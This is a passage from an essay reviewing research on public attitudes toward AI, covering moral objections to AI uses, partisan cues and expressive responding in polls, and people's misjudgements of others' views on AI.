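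Eriksson and colleagues' results also partly support the moralization thesis. Their formula explains 91.4% of the variation, but only 69.6% when it includes just risk and benefit, so people also care about qualities that a cost-benefit analysis would leave out. Those qualities may account for part of the 69.6% too, because applications that seem unnatural also tend to seem useless (a correlation of −0.62).

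People with more experience of an application found it more acceptable, including applications used by organisations, which people often encounter without choosing to (a median correlation of 0.21). This is some evidence against a strict moral rule, which shouldn't soften with familiarity. But these comparisons are between people at one time, and nobody has shown that the same objectors change their minds as they gain experience.

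### The reasons people give

Another way to look for moral rules is to ask people to explain their views. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether someone should develop each of five AI systems, why, and what would change their minds. A language model then sorted the explanations into cost-benefit reasons ("it gives more people access to medical advice") and rule-based ones. Its sorting agreed almost perfectly with that of human annotators on a test set.

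| AI system | Share who say it should be developed | Share who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Lawyer | 52% | not reported here |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

The shares given here are calculated from averages reported by Mun and colleagues. Rule-based reasons were most common for the AI teacher (30% of explanations) and the AI lawyer (22%), the two systems people were least keen to see developed. For IT support, 91% of explanations mentioned costs and benefits. With other reasons held constant, people who gave a rule-based reason were about 24 percentage points less likely to favour development, and they were more confident in their answers.

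The two types are hard to tell apart, though. The researchers give "human interaction is better" as an example of a rule-based reason, but the person who wrote it may have meant that children learn more from human teachers.

Hardly anyone in this study refused to name a condition for changing their mind. The paper gives the share as 0.02%, but that would be less than one of the roughly 985 answers, so the figure is probably a proportion, meaning 2%. Even if all those answers came from opponents, they would make up less than a tenth of opponents' answers, whereas most opponents in the moralization surveys were unwilling to change their minds.

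Much of that gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. Mun and colleagues had people complete a sentence such as "Lawyer AI should be developed if...", which prompts them to name a condition, whereas asking whether any benefit could change their minds encourages a firm no. Some of the conditions may also be impossible to meet, as when someone insists on "a human touch". But if wording can change the share of immovable opponents this much, it would be a mistake to treat "most opponents" as a fixed fact about the public.

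Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also studied people's explanations and found that moralizers typically defended their opposition in practical terms. This counts slightly against the idea that they want to look principled, since saying "it's simply wrong" would do that better. They may want to look reasonable instead. Or they may be borrowing arguments from what Kumar and colleagues, using a phrase from Dan Williams, call "a marketplace of rationalizations", in which writers gain attention by telling people what they want to hear. A person can also have both moral and practical objections, and mention the one a stranger is more likely to accept.

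### Where a moral objection stops

If people use moral language mainly to show that they are against AI, those who object to one use should also object to others. Military AI is a good test, because many people have a clear moral rule about it. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. They measured principled opposition with three statements, one of which was that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Respondents then rated six military uses, ranging from a system that recommends evacuation routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units with no human involved.

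Principled opposition was almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined. Its standardised coefficient, which puts all predictors on a common scale, was −0.02, compared with 0.63 for believing that AI benefits society. The coefficient was −0.17 for the fully autonomous lethal system and slightly positive, at 0.04, for the three non-lethal uses.

So people object to roughly what the rule forbids. A person who thinks machines shouldn't decide to kill has no reason to object to an AI that finds a safe road out of a battle. This favours conviction over a general display of hostility to AI, although someone displaying a principle could also know its limits. Jungherr and colleagues ran the comparison for the lethal system after seeing the weak overall result, so it deserves a little less weight than the analyses they had planned.

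It also suggests that the single factor has limits. Attitudes to AI art, companions and lawyers may share a general feeling that does not extend to a rule about killing. Even a moral rule that most people have heard of did not produce mass rejection. The autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

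### Giving up a benefit

The strongest evidence for conviction comes from the fourth moralization study. The researchers returned to two groups from the earlier surveys, one after 75 days and the other after 573, and gave them a grading task in which using AI could benefit them. Each additional standard deviation in the earlier moralization score was associated with 42% less AI use.

The survey answers predicted whether people would give up a benefit up to a year and a half later, which suggests the answers were more than empty talk. A respondent who only wanted to impress a survey company would have had every reason to take the benefit.

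People who moralize AI may also use it less for non-moral reasons, such as thinking it grades badly or having less practice with it. Someone who sees herself as a person who doesn't use AI may avoid it even when she is alone. The researchers could also see who used AI, so participants may still have abstained to send a message.

Outside the laboratory, abstaining from AI is often a message, and some abstainers say so. A writer published by the National Education Policy Center always opts out of facial recognition at airports, to keep up the habit and to make refusing easier for other people. The developer Simon Willison quotes a blogger named Chad who intends to be "AI Amish" and admires the Amish because they "bear witness" to an older way of life. Chad's abstention is a signal, but it also looks sincere, since he says that AI turns him into something he hates and he tried AI agents before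 rejecting them.

A better experiment would repeat the grading task and tell a random half of the participants that nobody could find out whether they had used AI. If people with high moralization scores avoided it equally in both groups, the wish to impress others would be an unlikely explanation. If they avoided it only when someone could see, their earlier answers would look more like display. Since people generally rely less on AI when others are watching, the researchers would need to check whether privacy changes the moralizers' behaviour more than everyone else's.

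### From refusing AI to regulating it

A person can refuse to use AI without wanting a law against it. The writer who opts out at airports says the goal is "making 'no' a viable option", not a full ban. In Mun and colleagues' study, 63% would let someone develop an AI telemarketer, but only 46% would use its service. But more people would use an AI teacher than think anyone should develop one, so at least a few would use one despite opposing its development. They needn't be hypocrites, because a parent may wish AI teachers didn't exist and still not want her child to be the only one without one.

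People who morally oppose AI altogether can't account for most of the demand for regulation. In Navigator Research's poll, 66% wanted more regulation of AI. In the moralization surveys, 44% opposed the least popular application. Even if all of them wanted more regulation, the other 22 points, a third of the total, would have to come from people who don't oppose that application. For an application that only 6% oppose, at least 60 of the 66 points would have to come from people who don't oppose it. These figures are rough because the surveys used different samples and dates, but most people who want AI regulated evidently don't reject it entirely.

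The kind of regulation matters as well. A law that requires safety tests for powerful models doesn't address the concerns of someone who objects to AI art on principle, and if she thinks AI art is wrong everywhere, she may want a ban. The qualities that Eriksson and colleagues measured suggest different remedies for different objections. Safety tests could reduce risk, labels on AI-made content could reduce dishonesty, and liability rules could restore accountability. In their formula for organisations' uses of AI, a drop from 60% to 20% in the share of people who call an application dishonest goes with a 0.9-point rise in acceptability. This is a correlation, so a labelling law might raise acceptability by less. No law short of a ban does much for people who find an application unnatural.

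The military results suggest that public backing for a treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't necessarily extend to limits on other military AI. Fear of AI also doesn't always lead people to favour restraint. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, perhaps because they expected hostile countries to use it. In the AIMS survey, by contrast, perceived risk was the best predictor of support for slowing AI down. Someone could consistently hold both views if she wants AI companies to slow down but doesn't want her country's army to fall behind.

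Moral opponents' influence on regulation also depends on whether they take part in the argument over it. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, thinks many of them don't. The critics who write the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 rejected a similar complaint from the business professor Ethan Mollick, pointing out that they had written a whole book, *The AI Con*. They say they are rejecting the way AI's boosters frame the discussion, not leaving it. People who refuse to use a chatbot can still write to a legislator, and a person who does both is at least putting some effort into her view.

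## Party and group identity

A voter's party can determine her view of AI as firmly as a moral rule can. If party leaders warn about AI, she may come to share their worry, or she may repeat the warning to a pollster to show loyalty. Only the second is expressive responding, but pollsters count both answers the same way.

### How a party can change an answer

Suppose a Republican hears President Trump argue that AI companies should regulate themselves, then tells a pollster that the government should leave AI alone. He may have learned this view from Trump. Few voters have time to study AI law, so many rely on a leader who shares their values, much as they rely on a doctor for medical advice. A party cue is information that a party or its leaders hold a position, and an opinion based on one can be sincere.

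A voter who shares Trump's position on AI may have reasoned his way to it because he wanted to end up there. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School calls this identity-protective cognition: people reason their way, often sincerely, to the beliefs that keep them in good standing with their group. One voter's opinion has practically no effect on what Congress does about AI, but he could lose friends over an opinion his group rejects. So he accepts arguments that suit his side and looks for flaws in the rest. He need not notice that he is doing this, and he would give the same answer if nobody could see it.

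Or he may privately want AI regulated and answer "leave it alone" just to back Trump.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested for identity-protective cognition in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of results, described to some as a skin-cream trial and to others as a comparison of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good at maths usually read the skin-cream table correctly. With the handgun table, they did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. In a later replication, Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find that numerate people were more biased than others. Nobody seems to have run a version about AI, although it would only require relabelling the table, for example as "states with and without an AI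 law".

The three explanations differ in what would change the Republican's answer. If he trusts Trump's judgement, he would change his mind after hearing that Trump had changed his. If he is protecting his identity, an argument for regulation would persuade him more if it came from a fellow Republican. If he is only showing support, a good enough reason to be accurate should change his answer, and researchers can give him one by paying for accuracy.

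### Paying for correct answers

When pollsters ask about the economy, people whose party holds the White House tend to give more positive answers than their opponents. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock et al., 2015) asked factual questions of this kind and paid some respondents for correct answers. Payment cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When respondents were also paid for admitting that they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%.

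An example shows why the payment for "don't know" matters. Suppose a Democrat gets 20 cents' worth of pleasure from an answer that makes a Republican president look bad. She thinks there is a 20% chance that unemployment rose last year and an 80% chance that it fell. With no payment, she says it rose. If a correct answer earns $1, "rose" is worth $0.40 to her ($0.20 in expected payment plus $0.20 in pleasure) and "fell" is worth $0.80, so she says "fell".

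If she has no idea and gives each answer a 50% chance, "rose" is worth $0.70 to her and "fell" $0.50. Raising the reward for a correct answer adds equally to both, so she will go on blaming the president however much the researcher offers. But she will choose "don't know" if it earns $0.75. Some of the gap between the parties therefore comes from people who have no belief to report and use the question to show support for their party.

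In the same year, Prior, Sood and Khanna's *You Cannot Be Serious* reported similar experiments on nationally representative samples. Payment narrowed the partisan gap, and so did an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. Since the appeal offered no money, some partisans had probably been treating factual questions as a chance to give an opinion.

The main objection to these studies is that paid respondents may give the answer they think the researcher will mark as correct, whether or not they believe it. A Republican who distrusts official unemployment figures can still report them to earn a dollar, and then the paid answer is the insincere one. Payment may also make people think harder, which would weaken identity-protective reasoning as well as cheering. Later studies also found less cheering. Peterson and Iyengar (2021) paid respondents and still found large gaps between the parties,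 which they attributed mostly to sincere differences in belief. Berinsky (2018) found little evidence that people who endorse political rumours are only pretending to believe them.

Schaffner and Luks (2018) tested this without using payments, by asking a question that anyone could answer by looking. They showed Americans photographs of the crowds at the 2009 and 2017 presidential inaugurations and asked which had more people. About 15% of Trump voters chose the visibly emptier 2017 crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. This suggests that roughly one Trump voter in eight knowingly gave a wrong answer to show support for Trump. The question had been in the news for days as a test of loyalty to him.

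Researchers could pay people for correct answers to study their factual beliefs about AI, but not their views on whether the government should regulate it, which have no correct answer. The correct answer to a forecast is often not known for years. Respondents who must wait until 2036 to learn whether AI destroyed more jobs than it created have little reason to give up the pleasure of supporting their side today. Someone who correctly predicts human extinction could never be paid. A researcher could instead pay people for predicting what a panel of experts will say, but that would measure their beliefs about the experts rather than about AI.

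### Before the parties took sides

Researchers have to look for party influence on opinions about AI regulation indirectly, for example in how those opinions have changed over time. If people adopt their party's view of AI, the gap between the parties' supporters should grow once the parties have taken positions.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) cites a 2019 survey by Zhang and Dafoe in which Democrats supported AI development more than Republicans did, the reverse of what one might expect today. Party did not significantly predict whether people thought AI governance was important.

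Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators between late 2021 and early 2022. Only about 2% of those invited took part, and Republicans were over-represented. Of those who answered, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between AI's benefits for innovation and its social and ethical risks, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called the risks a major concern.

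Democratic and Republican legislators disagreed more about methods, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. They also disagreed about uses of AI that touched on older disputes. For example, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police AI outweighed the benefits. Ordinary Democrats apparently hadn't adopted their legislators' view, because in another survey that Jacobson and colleagues cite, they were more willing than Republicans to let the police use AI for controversial purposes.

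The researchers also followed four bills that became law between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, a Republican sponsored a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, but colleagues who doubted that such bias existed objected. It passed unanimously after the sponsor dropped that requirement and kept only the public's right to inspect the software. The bail industry, which loses business when judges release people without bail, had helped draft the bill, so the consensus was partly due to commercial interest.

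In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. A small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, after insurers testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, Colorado restricted facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of that bill, and some Republicans who had vocally opposed the insurance bill voted for it.

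The same legislators could treat AI as a party matter one year and not the next. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that early laws were bipartisan because AI was not yet associated with either party, many of the measures were mild, and AI developers had not organised their lobbying. The consensus weakened as people connected AI to existing party disputes, such as racial justice, and proposed stricter rules. Jacobson and colleagues also suspect that some of the agreement was never real, because Republicans could accept a mild law to prevent a stricter one, while Democrats accepted it as a first step.

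None of this proves that legislators were signalling. A Republican who opposes burdens on business has a sincere reason to accept a requirement to notify job applicants but reject a reporting duty. The case studies also stop in 2022, so they are better evidence of how AI can become a party issue than of how far it has become one.

Among local officials, Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently than Republicans, but Republicans moved towards majority support between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. If party loyalty had been the main influence, the two groups would probably have moved apart.

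### Which party do people trust on AI?

By 2026, Trump had signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and had told technology executives that they should regulate themselves. Yet many people still didn't associate AI with either party. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

Polls that ask which party would handle AI better seem to disagree. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a September poll of 1,074 likely voters, describes a "significant advantage" for the Democrats. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) puts the Democratic lead at nine points, but the firm's earlier *Views of AI and Data Centers* put the Republicans two points ahead. Fox News (2026) found a five-point Democratic lead in April, within the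 margin of error, and YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026) found an exact tie in June.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, both the same or unsure | Democrats' share of those who chose a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, earlier poll | 23% | 25% | 52% | 48% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| YouGov, June 2026 | 17% | 17% | 66% | 50% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

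The polls differ largely in how many people choose a party, which depends on the answer options. Nearly everyone in the Fox News poll named a party. In the YouGov poll, two thirds said the parties were the same or that they weren't sure. People with no view on AI who must pick a side will presumably pick the party they generally prefer. Rasmussen Reports also had the Democrats eight points ahead in its midterm forecast that September, so a lead of about that size on AI may mostly reflect general party preference.

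The October poll could still reflect a real shift towards the Democrats. But its question compared Democrats with "Trump and Republicans", and a president's name is a party cue.

Partisans can use an answer to show loyalty only if they know which answer is the loyal one. In the October poll, 44% trusted neither side on AI or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration. Partisans will therefore find it much easier to show loyalty when a pollster asks about immigration than about AI.

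### Small gaps and larger ones

Republicans and Democrats give similar answers about the pace of AI and whether to regulate it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey in early 2026, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said the government had done too little. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* contrasts this with gaps of 65 to 76 points between the parties on other issues. The table shows how the gap varies by question. Its figures on pace come from YouGov (2026), on reviewing models from an AI Policy Institute poll described in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, on confidence from Pew Research Center (2026), and on other countries from a May poll by Fox News (2026).

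| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI will affect the country negatively (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| The government should review the most advanced models before release (Star-Telegram) | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 65% | 53% | 12 |
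| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well (Pew Research Center) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Worried about losing their job or hours to AI, among the employed (ScienceBlog) | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| The US should coordinate with other countries on AI rules (Fox News) | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |

The party gap in the top row limits how much party signalling can distort a poll about pace. Suppose Democrats and Republicans each make up a third of the public, privately agree, and give answers that differ by five points only because of signalling. The national figure would be 1.7 points too high if the whole gap came from Democrats exaggerating, or 1.7 points too low if it came from Republicans holding back.

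That calculation assumes that the parties reward different answers, which leads people with the same private concern to report different levels of it. If both parties rewarded alarm, members of both would exaggerate their concern and no gap would appear. If Republicans were privately more worried than Democrats but less willing to say so, signalling would make a real gap look smaller.

Independents have less party loyalty to show, so their answers are a rough check on whether both parties exaggerate. If loyalty were inflating alarm on both sides, independents should be less alarmed than either party. Among people with an opinion on the pace of AI, about 77% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 69% of Republicans said it is advancing too quickly, which puts independents between the parties. The share of all independents who said this was 59%, lower than in either party, but about a fifth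 of independents gave no opinion, compared with fewer than a tenth of Democrats or Republicans.

Among Republicans, 28% said the pace is about right, which is the answer that supports Trump. The 66% who said "too quickly" were disagreeing with the leader of their party, so their answers were not a show of support for him. Some of them may have been taking their cue from other Republicans who warn about AI, such as Senator Josh Hawley.

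Party gaps are larger when the question mentions someone partisans already like or dislike. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the Republican figure had dropped to 53% and the Democratic figure had risen to 65%. The national figure was 59% both times, so these changes aren't visible in the total.

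Confidence in the government changed in the same way. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do, which they did not in 2024. The obvious explanation is that Trump replaced a Democrat as president. The change needn't be signalling, because "the government" now refers to different people, and people can reasonably have more confidence in officials they agree with. A separate Pew survey from March 2025 also found Republicans more willing than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, 2025).

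Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of OpenAI. Axios (2026) reports that the company's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which was new to the ranking, had a gap of only one point between the parties, according to The Washington Times (2026). Earlier in 2026, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

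One would expect this result if Republicans had warmed to AI companies in general and Trump's order had cancelled this out for Anthropic. But there is no earlier score for Anthropic to check this against, and many respondents may have known too little about the company to hold a partisan view of it. In Navigator's October poll, 83% were unfamiliar with its chief executive.

The same poll appears to show Republicans responding to a party cue. Their net view of AI (the share favourable minus the share unfavourable) rose from −1 in September to +15 in early October, a few weeks after Trump's summit with AI companies. However, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit. If each survey included about 400 Republicans, a change of up to 13 points could be due to chance. September may also have been the unusual month, since Republicans had stood at +17 the previous December and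 several AI leaders called for a slowdown in September. Even in October, majorities of both parties wanted more regulation.

### Changing the party in the question

Polls can't show whether people hold a view because of their party. To test that, researchers have to keep the policy the same and change who is said to support it.

The closest work on AI is about its use in campaigns. *AI Use in Election Campaigns Alters Voter Perceptions of Electoral Integrity* (Lee-Geiller, 2024) examines how AI in campaigns affects voters' trust in elections, and attributes the effect partly to partisan bias. According to the University at Albany's announcement of the published version, *Study* (2026), voters' judgements depend on which party they believe is using the AI. This could be expressive responding, but a voter who sincerely thinks the other party cheats would also be more alarmed when it has a new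 tool. The effect of party may not be general, since during India's 2024 election, reading that rival campaigns were using deepfakes did not polarise people's attitudes to parties and leaders.

In a January 2026 survey that found voters willing to punish candidates over AI, the Institute for Family Studies randomly varied the candidate's party and position. One position was support for preemption, meaning laws that limit state regulation of AI. Republican leaders had twice tried to push such laws through Congress. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, his voters said they would be less likely to support a Republican who favoured preemption, but in blue states Republican voters preferred such a candidate.

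If Republicans were simply following their leaders, they should have done so most reliably in the reddest states. They may instead have been thinking of their state governments, which preemption would weaken. Republicans usually run those governments in red states and Democrats in blue ones, so this would be a kind of party interest, though not obedience to Trump. The institute has campaigned against preemption, and it admits that people's reports of how they would vote deserve some scepticism.

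The institute also measured agreement with statements about AI by well-known people, after removing the names. Sixty percent of voters agreed with Pope Leo's call for moral discernment, 44% with Hawley's attack on AI as a danger to working people, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. The institute could have tested the effect of cues by leaving the names in for a random half of the sample, which would have shown how many Democrats agree with Hawley only when they don't know he said it.

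A December 2025 poll by the campaign group Demand Progress (2025) told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the main people proposing a bill to stop states from regulating AI. Of the 747 who answered, 71% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose the bill and 14% wanted them to support it. No comparison group read the same question without the mention of Trump, so the poll cannot show how much of the 71% was due to him.

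Nobody seems to have published a test that randomly attributes the same AI regulation to Trump or to the Democrats. On other subjects, such attributions affect people's opinions. Ma and Miles (2025) varied the parties' positions on an imaginary free trade agreement. People supported it significantly less when they learned that their own party opposed it or the other party backed it. They were also more likely to look for further information, which suggests that some took the cue as a reason to examine the agreement more closely rather than simply following it. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope told some Republicans that Trump held a liberal position on an issue and others that he held a conservative one. Many moved toward the position they were told he held.

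To test whether party endorsements change opinions on AI regulation, researchers could describe a law that requires safety checks before companies release powerful models. A third of participants would read that Trump supports it, a third would read that Democrats in Congress support it, and a third would not be told who supports it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, the researchers would need about 1,500 Republicans and 1,500 Democrats for each version, or about 9,000 people. They could avoid deceiving anyone by using a provision that politicians in both parties have proposed. Republican proposals are plentiful, and include Senator Marsha Blackburn's for a TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

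Such an experiment would show how far party cues move opinion, but it would not separate people who sincerely adopted the view from people who were only showing support for their party. Asking again a month later without naming a sponsor would help a little. People who had adopted the view should still hold it, though some might have forgotten it, while the others would no longer have a party to support with their answer.

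### Cultural values

People might also want to share the views of groups other than parties. Kahan sorts people by cultural values. Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference from society, while egalitarians want more equality between groups defined by race, gender, wealth and political power. In his theory, a person treats a technology as dangerous partly because people with her values do.

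O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in April and May 2021. They measured these two values and two general traits, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology, with four questions each. They then asked separately about using AI and governing it, both for AI in general and for six uses, such as medical diagnosis and predictive policing.

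All four were important predictors of attitudes to AI. People who expected AI to benefit themselves or society were more supportive of using it, but expected benefit did not drive their support for governing it. This agrees with the Annenberg finding that the people most worried about their own jobs are not the strongest supporters of regulation. Because support for using AI and support for regulating it can have different causes, studies of AI use may not be a reliable guide to views on regulation.

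The results fit Kahan's theory but don't confirm it. An individualist who dislikes government interference in general will dislike it in AI too, and she can reach that view without any influence from a group. To detect identity protection, researchers would have to show individualists and egalitarians the same evidence about AI and see whether each group judges it by which side it supports, as in the handgun experiment. Aversion to risk isn't a group loyalty, and a cautious person who wants a new technology regulated is being consistent with her general caution.

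The analysis also assumes that values shape views of AI and not the reverse. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that AI was not prominent enough in public debate to change anyone's basic values. That was surely right in 2021. It is less certain today because people now argue about AI at work and at home, although they probably still form their views on equality before their views on AI.

### A trial that varies identity

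In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (2026), the economist Siyu Wang registered an experiment that would vary which group identity, if any, people think about, instead of measuring identity. Participants would first say what they expect AI to do to society. A random third would then reflect on an economic group they belong to, another third on a cultural group, and the rest would skip this step. Everyone would then answer policy questions about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, and divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social consequences of AI.

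If people who had just thought about their economic group gave more to an organisation that deals with economic harms, that would show that the identity someone has in mind affects which dangers of AI they want to address. It would not show that they are insincere, since a nurse who thinks about nurses before she thinks about AI may just remember a problem she cares about. The trial also doesn't vary party, and none of the four policies concerns AI escaping human control.

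Wang planned to finish collecting data by 1 November 2026 and has not yet published results. Wang plans to recruit 600 to 800 participants, or 200 to 267 in each group. With 200 per group, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between two groups, and with 267, a difference of 0.24. The penalty for using AI among the engineers in Acar and colleagues' experiment was 0.31, so the study could detect an effect of that size.

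However, identity might well push different people in opposite directions. If reflecting on their culture made some people give more to fight discrimination and others give less, the average would hardly change. To detect this, Wang has to split each sample in half by identity group and compare the effects in the two halves. That doubles the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect, to 0.56 standard deviations with 600 participants or 0.49 with 800. A few minutes of reflection would have to change donations a great deal to produce an effect that large, so a null result here would be weak evidence that identity doesn't matter. The calculation also doesn't adjust for testing several outcomes, which would make the smallest detectable effect larger still.

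### Canada, Germany and Italy

Some researchers think the parties have already begun to divide over AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues asked roughly 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, then sorted them into four groups by their answers. People who expected AI to replace workers favoured measures to slow or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs were associated with people's political preferences, and the researchers warn that politicians could exploit this.

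Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ask why AI has not become strongly polarising in advanced democracies. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Respondents knew little about AI, were widely pessimistic about its effect on jobs, and wanted the government to act.

The two studies can be reconciled. Borwein and colleagues find that people's politics help predict what they expect AI to do, which can be true even when majorities on both sides want action. This also fits the American polls, in which Democrats worry more than Republicans about their jobs, but people in both parties say the government has done too little.

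Germans and Italians are also pessimistic about AI and jobs, though they gain nothing by using a survey to support or oppose an American party. Their own parties could be sending cues, but in Germany these have been weaker than in the United States. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which compares German and American views on how AI systems should moderate content, describes digital policy in Germany as less politicised. Its researchers expected a distinct pattern only among supporters of the Greens, who had campaigned for strict rules online. If pessimism about AI and jobs is common even where parties have said little about it, party loyalty is unlikely to be its main source in the United States.

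## What people believe others think about AI

Someone who changes an answer about AI to please other people has to guess what they want to hear. That guess is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people believe, and it determines whether concern for reputation leads the person to overstate or understate their worry. The guess can be wrong, so an engineer may play down his worry to colleagues who privately share it. The "perceived norm" in the earlier model of a stated opinion is a second-order belief.

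Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) recount a 1931 survey in which Katz and Allport asked white members of college fraternities about admitting Black students. Most favoured admission but thought the other members opposed it, and the majority then voted against it.

### Measuring a guess about other people

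To find out whether people misjudge public opinion on AI, a researcher has to ask them both for their own view, such as whether AI is developing too quickly, and what percentage of Americans they think would say it is. If the average guess were 45%, compared with the 64% that Ortutay and Sanders report, people would be underestimating that share by 19 points.

A guess about how many people hold a view on AI must be compared with survey results for the same question and answer options. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys about AI. Negative views outnumber positive ones in all of them, but far fewer people report a positive view when a middle answer is available. In Pew's survey, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% chose the middle option. Someone who guesses that 30% of Americans are positive about AI is 21 points too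 high on Pew's question, but could be about right on a question with no middle option.

People also tend to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones on almost any topic, because those who are unsure guess a figure near the middle. For example, 64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast and 8% think it is moving too slowly. Someone whose guesses always fall halfway between the truth and 50% would put these shares at 57% and 29%. That person would seem to misjudge opinion about AI in particular, but would make the same errors on any topic where opinion was split the same way.

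Questions about what other people do or think have correct answers, so researchers can pay participants for accuracy, as they do with factual questions about politics. Incekara-Hafalir and Li (2025), in *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption*, registered a study that does this with 200 Australian university students. The students guess how many of their peers use generative AI and how many find it morally acceptable, and a few of those whose guesses are closest to the real averages earn a bonus. The study concerns AI use, and the researchers have not posted results.

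The payment rule affects which answer a respondent should give. Suppose she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 40% or 70%. If she earns a bonus only for landing within five points, she should say 40 or 70, because 55 would never earn it. If her pay falls with the square of her error, she should say 55, because her squared error would be 225, compared with an average of 450 for either 40 or 70.

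Another problem is that researchers score guesses against what others *say* in a survey. If 10 points of the 64% were exaggeration, a respondent who guessed 54% would be right about what Americans privately think, but the researcher would record her as underestimating their worry and she would lose money. So these studies can show that people misjudge each other's private views only if the survey answers are sincere.

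### People think others like AI less than they do

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), which reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 261, 247 and 253 participants. People consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this lowered their own intention to adopt it. The effects were medium-sized, which conventionally means a difference of about half a standard deviation or a correlation of about 0.3.

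This doesn't conflict with Roser's surveys, since people can be fairly negative about AI and still think others are more negative. But participants may have made themselves sound keener on AI than they were, which would create the same gap between their own attitudes and their guesses about other people's.

Perceived risk and outcome efficacy, the belief that using AI will achieve what one wants, accounted for part of the effect. People who thought that others disliked AI also tended to find it riskier and less useful. This suggests that others' supposed dislike had partly persuaded them, since someone who only wanted to fit in could avoid AI without thinking worse of it. However, people may also decide against AI first and then call it risky to justify the decision.

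If the same error affected answers to pollsters, polls would overstate how negative people are about AI. But the experiments measured intentions to use AI, not views on its risks or regulation.

By contrast, people seem to overestimate how much others use AI. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people expected others to use AI communication tools more often than they would themselves. The Chicago undergraduates likewise reported that their peers used AI more than they admitted using it themselves. People may therefore think that others use AI more than they themselves do, but like it less. Those who enjoy using it may keep quiet because of the social penalty.

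### Feeling more capable than other users

*I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT. On average, respondents thought they were better than others at using it critically, ethically and efficiently, and that they would benefit more from it. They can't all be right. Someone protecting their self-image would also claim to use ChatGPT more ethically than other people.

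The size of this gap in ability depended on how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew. People with a larger gap were less supportive of government regulation and more supportive of teaching people to use the tool well.

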